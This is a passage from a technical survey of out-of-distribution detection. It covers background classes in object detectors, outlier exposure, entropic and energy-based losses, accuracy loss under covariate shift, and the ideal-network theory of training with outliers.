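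The source of the outliers may explain part of this. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are labelled subsets of Tiny Images, so the known images and the outliers had the same origin and format. This is one strength of the design, because the network could not separate them by resolution or compression and had to use their content. But Tiny Images is a general collection of objects and scenes, and 100,000 random samples probably included many landscapes, streets and rooms, so the network had probably trained on scenes similar to those in the test. Close-up house numbers were probably rarer. The comparison with outlier exposure is also indirect, since the figures come from separate experiments with different training runs.

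The results on text were more uneven. Thulasidasan and colleagues trained a network to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative, with text from Wikipedia as the outliers. When the unknown inputs were descriptions of images, FPR95 was 71%, compared with 33% for outlier exposure. When they were film reviews from another website, it was 0.7%, compared with 33% for outlier exposure. The 0.7% counts as a success on the benchmark, but those reviews also express positive or negative opinions, so a useful classifier should probably have accepted them.

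### The background class in object detectors

Object detectors, which mark the objects in a photograph with boxes and label each one, have used an extra class on a large scale for years. Many detectors, such as Faster R-CNN, first propose a large number of boxes that might contain an object, then classify each box as one of the known classes or as "background". Most proposals contain only sky, grass or parts of walls, so a detector without a good way to reject them would produce many false labels.

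The training labels for this class come from what annotators left out. The training program compares each proposal with the annotators' boxes using the intersection over union (IoU), which is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that don't overlap to 1 for identical boxes. A proposal that matches an annotated object well gets that object's label. Traditionally, all other proposals are labelled as background. *Progressive Object Transfer Detection* (2020) criticises this practice because many of those proposals contain real objects.

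If the known classes include cups but not teapots, a box around a teapot is labelled background, just like a box around a patch of tablecloth. Training can also treat known objects as background if annotators miss them. *Extending One-Stage Detection with Open-World Proposals* (2022) describes this happening in photographs of groups where only some of the people were marked. *Learning to Detect Every Thing in an Open World* concludes that such labels train detectors not to detect unannotated objects, which keeps the detectors from learning what objects in general look like.

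The "background" class covers both empty regions and objects outside the detector's known classes, which can call for different actions. A program that counts cups should ignore a teapot, but a driving system that ignores an unfamiliar object on the road could cause an accident.

A background class does not reliably stop a detector from labelling unknown objects as known ones. Dhamija, Günther and colleagues (2020), in *The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection*, tested detectors trained on the 20 classes of the PASCAL VOC dataset, which include cows and horses but not elephants. Faster R-CNN labelled elephants "cow" with a score of 0.96 and "horse" with 0.93. RetinaNet, which has no background class and scores each known class separately, also detected a cow, with a score of 0.77. Detectors of the YOLO family first estimate whether a box contains a known object, but Dhamija and colleagues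 found that this estimate was also high for many unknown objects.

They also found that Faster R-CNN and similar detectors often give "background" a higher probability than the correct class, even for known objects. In use, these detectors therefore compare the probability of each known class with a threshold instead of picking the highest of the N + 1 outputs. The background class affects the result only by lowering the probabilities of the known classes.

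The 2020 paper introduced the wilderness impact to measure how much unknown objects lower a detector's precision, the share of its labels that are correct. It is the precision on images with only known objects divided by the precision after unknown objects are added, minus 1. If a detector produces 80 correct labels and 20 false ones, and unknown objects add 10 more false labels, precision falls from 80% to about 73% and the wilderness impact is 0.1.

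*Towards Open World Object Detection* (Joseph, Khan and colleagues, 2021) reports a related test of the detector Faster R-CNN. When the researchers added an equal number of images with unknown objects, the detector's mean average precision, the usual overall score for detectors, fell from 81.9 to 77.1. In a larger test, Faster R-CNN gave known labels to unknown objects 13,396 times.

A detector can have a low wilderness impact without noticing unknown objects. *Detecting the unknown in Object Detection* (2022) points out that a detector could get the best possible value by calling all of them background. Later work therefore also reports unknown recall, the share of unknown objects that a detector finds and labels "unknown".

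### Separating unknown objects from background

An early version of the 2020 paper, quoted by Gardiner (2019) in *The Elephant in the Image*, said that no existing design could separate background from unknown objects. Joseph and colleagues proposed such a design in 2021 and called the task open-world object detection. Their detector labels known objects, marks others as unknown, and learns new classes when a person later provides their labels.

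The detector ORE creates its own training examples of unknown objects. The part of Faster R-CNN that proposes boxes also estimates how likely each box is to contain any object. ORE takes the highest-scoring boxes that do not overlap an annotated object and trains on them as "unknown". It mislabelled unknown objects as known classes 8,234 times, close to the 7,080 errors of a detector also trained with labels for the unknown objects. Its errors included labelling a giraffe as a horse. ORE also used a small validation set with labelled unknown objects to set its final decision rule.

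Labels that a detector generates for itself are often wrong. They frequently mark parts of known objects or background as unknown objects, according to Heo, Park and Park (2026) in *Detecting Unknown Objects via Energy-based Separation for Open World Object Detection*. For instance, a box around a dog's head may be labeled an "unknown object". *Towards Sparsely Annotated Open-World Object Detection* (2026) adds that known objects that annotators missed make it even harder to separate known from unknown.

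Other researchers changed what counts as background, so that the detector doesn't learn to treat everything without a label as empty. *Learning to Detect Every Thing in an Open World* pastes annotated objects onto a background made from a small piece of the image, which leaves few unannotated objects, according to *Exploring Transformers for Open-world Instance Segmentation* (2023). *Improving Open-World Object Localization by Discovering Background* (Singh, Jones and colleagues, 2025) finds regions that are repetitive and contain little information, and uses only those regions to train the detector on what background looks like.

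Heo and colleagues instead give known and unknown objects separate sets of directions in feature space. Training pushes annotated objects towards one set and objects that the detector itself has labelled unknown towards the other, while background should score low on both. Previous methods pushed unknown objects away from the known classes but did little to separate them from background. This method is designed to do both, although it still depends on the detector's own labels for the unknown objects.

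A detector can also predict separately whether a box contains an object and which class the object belongs to. In *Beyond Known Objects* (2026), a box with high confidence for a known class gets that label. If confidence is low, the detector uses a second score, for "objectness", to label the box as an unknown object or background. This score has to work on kinds of object that were not annotated, so it should depend on what objects have in common.

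Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *NEST*, traced what happened to unknown objects in a detector with one extra output for everything outside the known classes, including background. The detector located and correctly labelled 61% of the unknown objects but then discarded them, because it could keep only a limited number of boxes per image and background boxes scored higher on the extra output. This is a natural result of combining unknown objects and background in one output, since a patch of sky looks less like a dog than a zebra does.

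Their solution was to rank boxes by how well each seems to fit an object. The network learns to predict a box's IoU with the nearest annotated object. Training leaves out boxes with little overlap, since these may contain unannotated objects, so the network never learns that a zebra is a bad fit. The extra output still determines whether a box is known, after a correction for the large number of "not known" examples in training, which subtracts half the logarithm of the ratio of "not known" to known examples from the extra logit. If that ratio were 99 to 1, this would reduce the odds of "not known" by a factor of about 10.

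Unknown recall rose from 14.4% for the best earlier detector to 42.5% in the most favourable comparison, and from 28.7% to 29.8% in the least favourable. Part of the gain came from labelling more boxes "unknown", but when the detectors labelled equal numbers of boxes "unknown", the new one still found 1.2 to 1.6 times as many unknown objects as earlier ones. Its unknown recall never exceeded 43.5%, so it missed more than half of the unknown objects in every test.

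Zhang and colleagues also divide the unknown class into broader groups, such as "animal". They model each group as regions around its known members, widened to leave room for others. The program learns how much to widen them by hiding one class at a time during training. If giraffes are hidden, for example, a giraffe should still fall within the "animal" region around dogs. An unfamiliar zebra could then be labeled "animal", which suggests that it may move.

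Even these tests are easier than detecting something entirely new. Joseph and colleagues note that many "unknown" classes already appear, unlabelled, in the training photographs. The detector may have processed many zebras as background, or labelled some of them "unknown" itself, before it is tested on zebras as unknown objects.

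## Training the network to be unsure on outliers

As an alternative to an unknown class, Dhamija and colleagues proposed in 2018 keeping the K ordinary outputs and training the network to divide the probability evenly among them when the input is an outlier. A network with ten known classes should then give each class about 10% for an outlier, so a threshold on the highest probability can reject the input.

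### The entropic open-set loss

The loss function for this training is the entropic open-set loss:

$$L_E(x) = \begin{cases} -\log p_y & \text{if } x \text{ belongs to known class } y \\ -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K} \log p_c & \text{if } x \text{ is a training outlier} \end{cases}$$

The first line is ordinary cross-entropy. The second averages the cross-entropy over all K classes, as if the outlier belonged equally to each, and is lowest when every class gets a probability of 1/K. If the cat-and-dog network gives a training photograph of an aeroplane 97% dog and 3% cat, this penalty is about 1.8. At 50% each it is 0.69, the minimum for two classes. For the 97% and 3% prediction, the gradient pushes the "dog" logit down and the "cat" logit up, each with a strength of 0.47, whereas an unknown class would have pushed both down.

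If the only known classes are cat and dog, an even split could come from either an outlier or an ambiguous photograph of a cat or dog. More classes make the two easier to separate. A network with ten classes can give the ambiguous photograph 50% cat and 50% dog, and give an outlier 10% for each class.

The second line depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of 6 and 6 satisfy it just as well as logits of 0 and 0. Dhamija and colleagues proved that, if the logits have no constant terms, the loss on an outlier is lowest when all the features are zero, because every logit is then zero. But other features can also produce equal logits, and a small change to those features may make the network confident again.

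### Shrinking the features of outliers

The Objectosphere loss, from the same paper, therefore adds a term for the length of the feature vector h(x), which is the square root of the sum of its squared values:

$$L_O(x) = L_E(x) + \lambda \begin{cases} \max(\xi - \lVert h(x) \rVert,\, 0)^2 & \text{if } x \text{ is known} \\ \lVert h(x) \rVert^2 & \text{if } x \text{ is a training outlier} \end{cases}$$

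The added term penalises any outlier whose features are not all zero, and any known input whose feature vector is shorter than a chosen length ξ. The weight λ sets how much the lengths count compared with the probabilities. If ξ is 50, a photograph of a cat with a feature length of 40 adds 100λ to the loss, and one with a length of 60 adds nothing. With this term, the loss for an outlier is at its minimum only when all its features are zero.

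The idea came from ordinary networks, where unknown inputs already had shorter features on average than known ones. In a digit network trained without outliers, the average feature length was 95 for digits and 32 for unseen unknowns. The entropic loss alone changed these averages to 50 and 1.5, and the Objectosphere loss changed them to 77 and 2.2. Because the lengths differ so much, Dhamija and colleagues also tried scoring each input by its highest probability multiplied by its feature length.

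The table gives the share of known inputs that each network classified correctly when it could accept one unknown input in 1,000. As in the earlier comparison, the training outliers are handwritten letters for the digit networks (first three rows) and half of CIFAR-100's broad categories for the CIFAR-10 networks (last two).

| Unseen unknowns | No outliers | Unknown class | Entropic | Objectosphere |
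|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devanagari characters | 0% | 44% | 87% | 91% |
| Letters in printed typefaces | 34% | 72% | 86% | 90% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 86% | 95% | 98% | 97% |
| House numbers | 29% | 30% | 23% | 34% |
| The other half of CIFAR-100 | 7% | 16% | 18% | 19% |

The first row shows a large gain, but the digit network had only two features, which puts the unknown class at a particular disadvantage. Printed letters are also similar to the handwritten ones the network trained on. With CIFAR-10 and house numbers, the gains mostly vanished, and the entropic loss did worse than training without outliers. Multiplying by the feature length raised the Objectosphere results in the last two rows to 39% and 26%, the best in the comparison, but the network still rejected or mislabelled most of the photographs from known classes.

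One likely reason for the difference is that digits, Latin letters and Devanagari characters all consist of strokes, so a network that learns which strokes make a digit has learned something useful about all three. A network learns less about house numbers from photographs of animals and household objects.

### Outlier exposure

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, used essentially the same loss with much larger and more varied collections of outliers. For classifiers, it is

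$$L = \text{average over known examples of } (-\log p_y) \; + \; \lambda \times \text{average over outliers of } \Big(-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K} \log p_c\Big).$$

The second term is the outlier penalty from the entropic loss, weighted by λ, which is 0.5 for images and 1 for text. In most of the image experiments, Hendrycks and colleagues trained a network normally and then fine-tuned it with this loss for ten more passes through the known data. They chose λ using artificial unknowns, such as known images cut into 16 squares and shuffled, so they did not need examples of the unknowns used in the final tests.

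The outliers for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the house numbers came from Tiny Images. Those for Tiny ImageNet and the scene collection Places365 came from a version of ImageNet with about 22,000 categories, minus the usual thousand. The text classifiers used sentences from Wikipedia as outliers. In the table, "false alarms" are known inputs that a network flagged as unknown at a threshold that caught 95% of the unknown images or 90% of the unknown texts. The figures are averages over eight to ten kinds of unknown input, and the score is the highest softmax probability.

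| Known data | False alarms before | False alarms after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 6.3% | 0.1% | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | 34.9% | 9.5% | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.7% | 38.5% | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 66.3% | 14.0% | 0.65 | 0.92 |
| Places365 | 63.5% | 28.2% | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| Newsgroup posts, by topic | 42.4% | 4.9% | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| Questions, by type | 43.5% | 0.8% | 0.82 | 0.99 |
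| Film reviews, by sentiment | 74.9% | 27.3% | 0.62 | 0.89 |

Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that the networks had learned cues that carry over to unseen anomalies. Their best example is the house-number network, which rejected emojis and photographed letters almost perfectly after training with natural photographs as outliers. However, it was already good at this before that training, with false-alarm rates of 11% and 6%.

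The evidence from the other image networks is harder to interpret. Three of the eight kinds of unknown in the CIFAR tests were random noise or computer-generated blobs, which lower the average false-alarm rate. On the five sets of photographs, the CIFAR-100 network's false-alarm rate fell from 70% to 53%, a much smaller gain than in the table. Hendrycks and colleagues also removed only the pictures in the CIFAR collections from Tiny Images, so it probably still contained pictures similar to many of the "unseen" anomalies, as in the tests of the abstention class.

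Near unknowns gave mixed results. When CIFAR-10 was known and CIFAR-100 unknown, the AUROC rose from 0.88 to 0.93. With the roles reversed, it rose from 0.754 to 0.757. With Places365 known and 69 other scene categories unknown, it rose from 0.62 to 0.63. Tiny Images surely contains plenty of cats, ships and lorries, so a lack of suitable outliers does not easily explain the small gain when CIFAR-100 was known. Tiny Images probably also contains unlabelled pictures of CIFAR-100's own classes, and using them as outliers trains the network to be unsure about things it should recognise.

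The same approach works for models that estimate how probable an input is instead of classifying it. One such model of CIFAR-10 images rated house numbers as more probable than the images it was trained on, with an AUROC of 0.16, far below chance. Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned it to rate outliers as less probable than known images, and the AUROC rose to 0.76.

Hendrycks and colleagues also tried a reject class with the same outliers and found it less competitive than equal probabilities. Thulasidasan and colleagues later found the reject class better in most of their tests. In theory the two designs can hold the same information about whether an input is known, so the results probably differ because of details in training and scoring. Scoring certainly matters, since false alarms on Places365 fell from 28% to 20% when Hendrycks and colleagues measured how far all the probabilities were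 from an even split instead of using only the highest one.

### Energy-based fine-tuning

A score can also use the size of the logits, which softmax discards. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, used the quantity

$$E(x) = -\log\left(e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}\right),$$

which they call the energy of an input. It is low when at least one logit is large. Logits of 4 for "cat" and 1 for "dog" give an energy of −4.05, while −6 and −9 give 5.95.

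The energy score works with any trained classifier. On CIFAR-10, replacing the highest softmax probability with the energy reduced the average FPR95 from 51% to 33%. But the score fails if an unknown input produces a large logit. The aeroplane with logits of 6.0 and 2.5 has an energy of −6.03, so it would be scored as more familiar than the cat, which has an energy of −4.05.

Liu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned networks to separate the energies of known inputs and outliers:

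$$L = \text{cross-entropy} + \lambda \Big[ \underset{\text{known}}{\text{average}} \max(0,\, E(x) - m_{\text{in}})^2 + \underset{\text{outliers}}{\text{average}} \max(0,\, m_{\text{out}} - E(x))^2 \Big].$$

For CIFAR-10, the best limits were −23 for known inputs and −5 for outliers. The first term in the brackets penalises known inputs with an energy above −23, and the second penalises outliers with an energy below −5. A known photograph at −20 gets a penalty of 9, the aeroplane at −6.03 gets about 1.1 if it is a training outlier, and an outlier at −3 gets none. If training succeeds, no energies fall between the two limits.

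The energy limit has much in common with the Objectosphere loss, since both control the size of the network's response as well as how it divides the probability. If an outlier's features are all zero and the output layer has no constant terms, the outlier's energy is minus the logarithm of the number of classes, or −2.3 for ten classes, which would also satisfy the energy limit.

Liu and colleagues compared their method with outlier exposure, using Tiny Images as outliers for both. Their method had a lower average FPR95 than outlier exposure, at 3.3% versus 8.5% on CIFAR-10 and 48% versus 58% on CIFAR-100. The improvement on CIFAR-100 was very uneven. The share of accepted house numbers dropped from 66% to 29%, but for one set of resized scene photographs it only dropped from 69% to 65%. A score based on distances between features accepted 21% of those scenes without any fine-tuning of the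 network.

Which of the two methods does better also depends on the outliers. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, tested both on CIFAR-10 with two outlier collections. Energy fine-tuning had the lower FPR95 with small versions of ImageNet pictures (3.6% against 6.6%), but outlier exposure had the lower FPR95 with TIN-597 (11.6% against 19.4%).

### Lost accuracy on changed inputs

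None of this seemed to reduce accuracy on the known classes by much. In the original outlier exposure experiments, the CIFAR-10 network's error rate rose from 5.16% to 5.27%. Training with outliers from the start, instead of only during fine-tuning, lowered it to 4.26%. Liu and colleagues found similarly small changes. But these figures come from test images that closely resemble the training images.

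In 2025, Li and colleagues tested how outlier exposure affects accuracy under covariate shift, where the classes stay the same but the images change. They trained one network on CIFAR-10 normally and another with outlier exposure, using TIN-597 as the outliers. They then tested both on CIFAR-10 images with added corruptions such as noise, and on photographs of the same ten classes from two other collections, STL-10 and CINIC-10. Outlier exposure reduced accuracy by more than 10 percentage points on these tests, and also reduced it on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. The network became better at detecting most kinds of unknown, though not handwritten digits.

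Zhang and colleagues had found the same problem with Gaussian noise in 2024. The results below are for CIFAR-10, with small ImageNet pictures as outliers. The last row shows their method.

| Training | Accuracy, ordinary images | Accuracy, noisy images | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers | 96.1% | 87.4% | 42.0% |
| Outlier exposure | 96.0% | 72.6% | 6.6% |
| Energy fine-tuning | 96.1% | 79.0% | 3.6% |
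| Decoupled uncertainty learning | 96.0% | 88.0% | 5.9% |

Ordinary accuracy, in the first column, barely changes, so checking it alone would miss the 15-point loss under noise. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, outlier exposure caused almost no loss under noise, but it also helped little, lowering FPR95 only from 58% to 54%.

Zhang and colleagues explain the loss with a theorem. Let R be the average outlier penalty on unknown test inputs, which is at least log K and equals log K when every prediction is perfectly even. Then

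$$\text{cross-entropy on changed known inputs} \;\geq\; C - \sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{R - \log K} - 2d,$$

where C is a constant and d measures how differently networks of the given type can behave on changed known inputs and on unknown ones. As training makes the predictions on unknown inputs more even, R − log K shrinks and the lower bound on the cross-entropy rises. If d is small, the network cannot be unsure about unknown things without also becoming unsure about noisy cats.

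The theorem has two limitations. If d is large, the bound can fall below zero and rule out nothing. Cross-entropy also rises when a network becomes less confident about a correct label, so a higher value need not mean more mistakes. The evidence that labels become wrong comes from the experiments.

Another possible cause is that the network learns to recognise where the outliers came from. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) warns that detectors trained on outliers tend to overfit the covariate shift between datasets. This could explain part of what Li and colleagues found, because their outliers came from ImageNet, as did the photographs in STL-10 and many of those in CINIC-10. A network that had learned to be unsure about pictures that look like ImageNet's would also be unsure about a photograph of a cat from ImageNet.

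Some loss of confidence may be welcome. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues that covariate shifts range from harmless corruptions to artefacts that make the task impossible, and that a model should reject the latter. It would be reasonable to reject a photograph so noisy that nobody could identify the animal, but the networks trained without outliers still labelled 87% of the noisy images correctly, so most were recognisable. An agent that asked for help whenever its network was unsure would ask about many images that an ordinary network would have labelled correctly. If its network made new mistakes confidently, the agent would act on the wrong labels.

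### Attempts to keep the accuracy

The simplest remedy is to give the outliers less weight. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues varied the weight λ. For energy fine-tuning, a weight of 0.0001 reduced FPR95 from 21% to 15% and left the error rate on noisy images at about 9.5%. A weight of 0.1 reduced FPR95 to 6%, but the error rate rose to 24%. For outlier exposure, even the smallest weight, 0.0005, raised the error rate from 9.5% to 13.6%, while cutting FPR95 from 35% to 8%. A weight 1,000 times as large reduced FPR95 by less than 3 more points and raised the error rate by another 5 points. A designer who measures both rates can therefore choose a weight that gives much of the reduction in FPR95 with a smaller rise in the error rate.

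Decoupled uncertainty learning, the method in the last row of the table, is designed to avoid the trade-off. The network outputs a Dirichlet distribution, which describes a range of possible class probabilities instead of a single set. Parameters of 90 for "cat" and 10 for "dog" mean the probability of "cat" is close to 90%. Parameters of 9 and 1 have the same average but a much wider spread. Fine-tuning widens the spread on outliers and penalises any change in the average prediction. A noisy image of a cat can then keep its label even if its spread increases, and the spread is the score used to reject unknown inputs.

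On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, this kept accuracy under noise equal to or slightly above that of the network trained without outliers, while FPR95 stayed close to that of the other methods. Adding the penalty on changed predictions to energy fine-tuning also worked fairly well. It raised accuracy on noisy images from 79% to 87%, but also raised FPR95 from 3.6% to 6.2%. Adding it to outlier exposure restored the accuracy but raised FPR95 from 6.6% to 29.6%. This makes sense because outlier exposure is meant to change predictions on outliers. The main comparison used only Gaussian noise, so it is a narrower test than the one by Li and colleagues, which included photographs from other collections.

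*Predictive Sample Assignment* addresses the influence of the dataset directly. When the extra training images are unlabelled, some may belong to known classes. The method sorts them into three groups instead of two, so that its selections of known images and outliers are more reliable. An unlabelled cat image from another collection can then help the network learn what cats look like, instead of being treated as an outlier because of its source.

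Other recent work has focused on detection and ordinary accuracy. *Rank-1 Weight-Corrected Trainable Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) corrects a method that combines weights from different stages of training. With outlier exposure on CIFAR-100, the correction raised accuracy from 69.9% to 72.7%, but ordinary fine-tuning reached 73.9%.

*Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Shen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) introduces RecOE, which uses the network's features instead of its class probabilities. RecOE learns two small sets of directions, one that reconstructs the features of known inputs well and one that does so for outliers. The score is the reconstruction error with the outlier directions minus the error with the known-input directions, so a familiar input should score high. On CIFAR-10, RecOE had an FPR95 of 4.4%, compared with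 13.8% for outlier exposure, and its accuracy was 94.7%, down from 94.8% before fine-tuning.

RecOE might also avoid some of the damage under covariate shift, because it does not train the network to give outliers equal probabilities. The main experiments by Shen and colleagues do not test this, because they measure accuracy only on ordinary images.

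## What an ideal network learns from training outliers

*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) derives what an unknown class, outlier exposure and energy-based fine-tuning would each produce with unlimited training data and a network flexible enough to reach the lowest possible loss. All three results depend on how common known inputs are relative to training outliers at each point in input space. The methods differ in how they combine this relative frequency with the class probabilities.

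### The share of known inputs at each point

Suppose that 100 training examples are so similar that the network has to give them all the same output, and that 30 of them are known inputs and 70 are outliers. If the network gives each a probability q of being known, the total cross-entropy is

$$-30 \log q - 70 \log (1 - q).$$

This is 76.5 at q = 0.1, falls to its minimum of 61.1 at q = 0.3, and is 69.3 at q = 0.5. The best probability q is the share of known inputs among the examples.

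The same holds at every point x. Let p(x|i) be the density of known inputs there, meaning how concentrated they are around x, and let p(x|o) be the density of training outliers. (The i stands for "in-distribution".) If p(i) and p(o) are the proportions of the two groups in training, the share of known inputs at x is

$$p(i|x) = \frac{p(i)\,p(x|i)}{p(i)\,p(x|i) + p(o)\,p(x|o)}.$$

An ideal network assigns each known class y the probability p(i|x) × p(y|x,i), where p(i|x) is the probability that the input x is known and p(y|x,i) is the probability of class y if it is. The network assigns the remaining probability, 1 − p(i|x), to its unknown class.

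With equal numbers of known inputs and outliers, dividing p(i|x) by 1 − p(i|x) gives the ratio of the two densities. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Class Ratio Estimation* (2022) uses this to estimate the ratio with an ordinary two-class classifier, without modeling either density.

If the unknown inputs encountered in use came from the same distribution as the training outliers, no score could rank inputs better than p(i|x). This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma: among all tests that wrongly reject a given share of known inputs, the one based on the density ratio misses the fewest outliers. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, point out that the ratio therefore gives the best possible AUROC. The lemma does not guarantee this for unseen unknowns, which come from some other distribution.

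### Known inputs around 0, outliers around 6

In a simple example, each input is a single number x. Known inputs follow N(0,1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Training outliers follow N(6,1), and there are equally many of both. The log-odds that an input is known are then

$$\log \frac{p(i|x)}{1 - p(i|x)} = -\frac{x^2}{2} + \frac{(x-6)^2}{2} = 18 - 6x.$$

At x = 0 the log-odds are 18, or about 66 million to 1 in favour of "known". They fall to 0 at x = 3, halfway between the two groups, and to −18 at x = 6. Computing them takes only a weight of −6 and a constant of 18, so even a one-layer network could learn the ideal answer exactly.

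Suppose the network receives a novel input at x = −6. Known inputs at least six standard deviations from the centre occur about twice in a billion. Yet the log-odds are 54, so the network accepts this input far more firmly than the most typical known one. This happens because, although the density of known inputs is 66 million times lower at −6 than at 0, the density of outliers at −6 is about 3 × 10²³ times lower than that of known inputs.

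The value −6 is very unlikely under the known distribution, but even less likely under the outlier distribution. This is the problem a Bayesian faces when every hypothesis under consideration is false.

A network with an unknown class therefore learns to recognise one specific alternative to the known classes, defined by its training outliers, rather than everything else. It has no output for an input that fits neither the known classes nor that alternative.

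### Three ways to score an input

For an ideal network with an unknown class, the two scores described earlier, the probability of "known" and the highest probability of any known class, are

$$s_1(x) = p(i|x), \qquad s_2(x) = p(i|x) \, \max_y p(y|x,i).$$

The second is the probability used in Chow's rule, as long as the unknown inputs the network meets after deployment resemble the training outliers and are as common as they were in training. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) also uses an estimate of the density ratio in its rules for rejecting both likely errors and outliers.

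Outlier exposure leads to a third score. At any point x, a share p(i|x) of the training examples have real labels, and the rest have a target of 1/K for every class. Cross-entropy is lowest when the prediction equals the average of these targets, so the ideal network gives class y a probability of

$$p(i|x)\,p(y|x,i) + \frac{1}{K}\big(1 - p(i|x)\big).$$

The highest of these probabilities is

$$s_3(x) = p(i|x)\left[\max_y p(y|x,i) - \frac{1}{K}\right] + \frac{1}{K}.$$

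The ideal energy in energy-based fine-tuning ranks inputs exactly as $s_1$ does, so the method does not add a fourth score. Bitterwolf and colleagues proved that this energy changes linearly with p(i|x) between its two limits. With the limits of −23 and −5 used for CIFAR-10, an input that is equally likely to be known or an outlier gets an energy of −14.

To compare the scores in the example, suppose the known inputs belong to two classes, A and B, and a known input at $x$ is B with probability $1/(1 + e^{-2x})$. Known inputs near 0 are then ambiguous, while those far from 0 clearly belong to one class.

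| x | Highest class probability, if known | $s_1$ | $s_2$ | $s_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 (novel) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0 (typical known input) | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 3 (halfway) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 6 (typical outlier) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

All three scores accept the novel input at −6. As with cats and dogs, the third also gives the same value to an ambiguous known input and a typical outlier.

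More classes do not always remove this problem. Bitterwolf and colleagues imagine a network that sorts photographs of one-euro coins by country, with poker chips as the training outliers. One side of the coin is the same in every country, so the best prediction for a photograph of that side is 1/K for each country. Outlier exposure trains the network to make the same prediction for poker chips, so $s_3$ is the same for both. An unknown class gets a probability near 0 for the shared side of the coin and near 1 for the chip, so $s_1$ separates them. $s_2$ also separates them, because it is 1/K for the shared side and about 0 for the chip.

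In practice, the choice among methods of training with outliers made little difference on average, and Bitterwolf and colleagues concluded that there was "no clear best choice". They trained networks with the same architecture and schedule on five combinations of known data and outliers. The average FPR95 was 61% without outliers, 19.5% with outlier exposure, and between 19.3% and 19.6% with an unknown class, across all three scores. A network with a separate known-or-outlier output, trained together with the ordinary classifier, reached 18.4% to 18.9%.

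The differences between $s_1$ and $s_2$ are larger for particular kinds of unknown than they are on average. One network with an unknown class was trained with CIFAR-10 as the known data and OpenImages, a large and varied photo collection, as the outliers. It accepted 2% of house numbers under $s_1$ and 8% under $s_2$. For CIFAR-100 images, which are near unknowns, it accepted 72% under $s_1$ and 55% under $s_2$. A network trained without outliers accepted 60% of the CIFAR-100 images, so it detected these near unknowns better than the network with an unknown class did under $s_1$.

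Both CIFAR collections come from Tiny Images, which probably explains much of this, because an ideal network uses any difference between known inputs and outliers, even in how the images were resized. When the training outliers came from Tiny Images instead, $s_1$ accepted only 25% of the CIFAR-100 images. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend $s_2$ as the safest choice when it is unclear which unknowns will appear, because it also uses the classifier's confidence and depends less on the training outliers.

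### Spreading the outliers evenly

The network in the example accepts −6 because all its outliers lie on the other side. If the designer instead spreads them evenly from −10 to 10, their density is 0.05 throughout that range. The network then gives "known" a probability above one half only where the density of known inputs exceeds 0.05, which is within about 2.04 of zero. It now rejects −6 and still accepts 96% of the known inputs.

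But a new class may also appear in the middle of the known inputs. It might be centred at 1.5, for example, where the density of known inputs is 0.13 and the network gives "known" a probability of 0.13 / (0.13 + 0.05), or about 72%. If the standard deviation of the new class is 0.2, the network accepts more than 99% of it. The training outliers are spread evenly, so the network can't learn from them that unknown inputs are more likely near 1.5 than elsewhere.

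Data from the system's actual use could indicate this. Scott and Blanchard (2009), in *Novelty detection*, proposed training a classifier to separate known inputs from unlabelled ones collected in use, even if most of the unlabelled ones are known too. If a share π of them is novel, the density of unlabelled inputs divided by the density of known inputs is

$$(1 - \pi) + \pi \, \frac{p(x|\text{novel})}{p(x|i)}.$$

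This ratio increases with the ratio for novel inputs alone, so the two rank inputs in the same order. If 10% of the inputs in use belonged to the new class at 1.5, the ratio would be about 2.4 there and 0.9 wherever the new class was absent. The method adapts to any kind of novelty if examples of it are already arriving, but it is harder to apply in practice when they are rare.

### Why density estimation amounts to training on noise

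Another approach appears to need no outliers. A designer fits a model to the density of known inputs and rejects any input whose density is low. Bishop's 1994 paper *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* proposed a measure of novelty for checking whether a network's outputs were reliable. As Zhang and Wischik explain, Bishop treated the problem as a choice between two distributions and took the density of the outliers to be a constant. With a constant c and equal numbers of both, the share of known inputs becomes

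$$p(i|x) = \frac{p(x|i)}{p(x|i) + c},$$

which rises whenever p(x|i) rises. Ranking inputs by their density therefore gives the same order as an ideal network trained to separate known inputs from uniform noise. In the example, accepting inputs within 2.04 of zero is the same as accepting those with a density above 0.05.

Steinwart, Hush and Scovel had already proved a more general version in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection* (2005). In their version, the outliers can follow any chosen reference distribution. If the designer trains on ρ outliers for each known input, the ideal classifier favours "known" exactly where the density of known inputs is more than ρ times the reference density. With five evenly spread outliers per known input, the accepted range in the example shrinks to within 0.97 of zero. The choice of reference distribution thus helps define what counts as an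 anomaly. Many density methods implicitly use a uniform one.

In *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) proved that scoring inputs by density gives the best possible AUROC if the unknown inputs are uniformly distributed. Scott and Blanchard warn that density can do arbitrarily badly if the unknown inputs are far from uniform and overlap with the known inputs.

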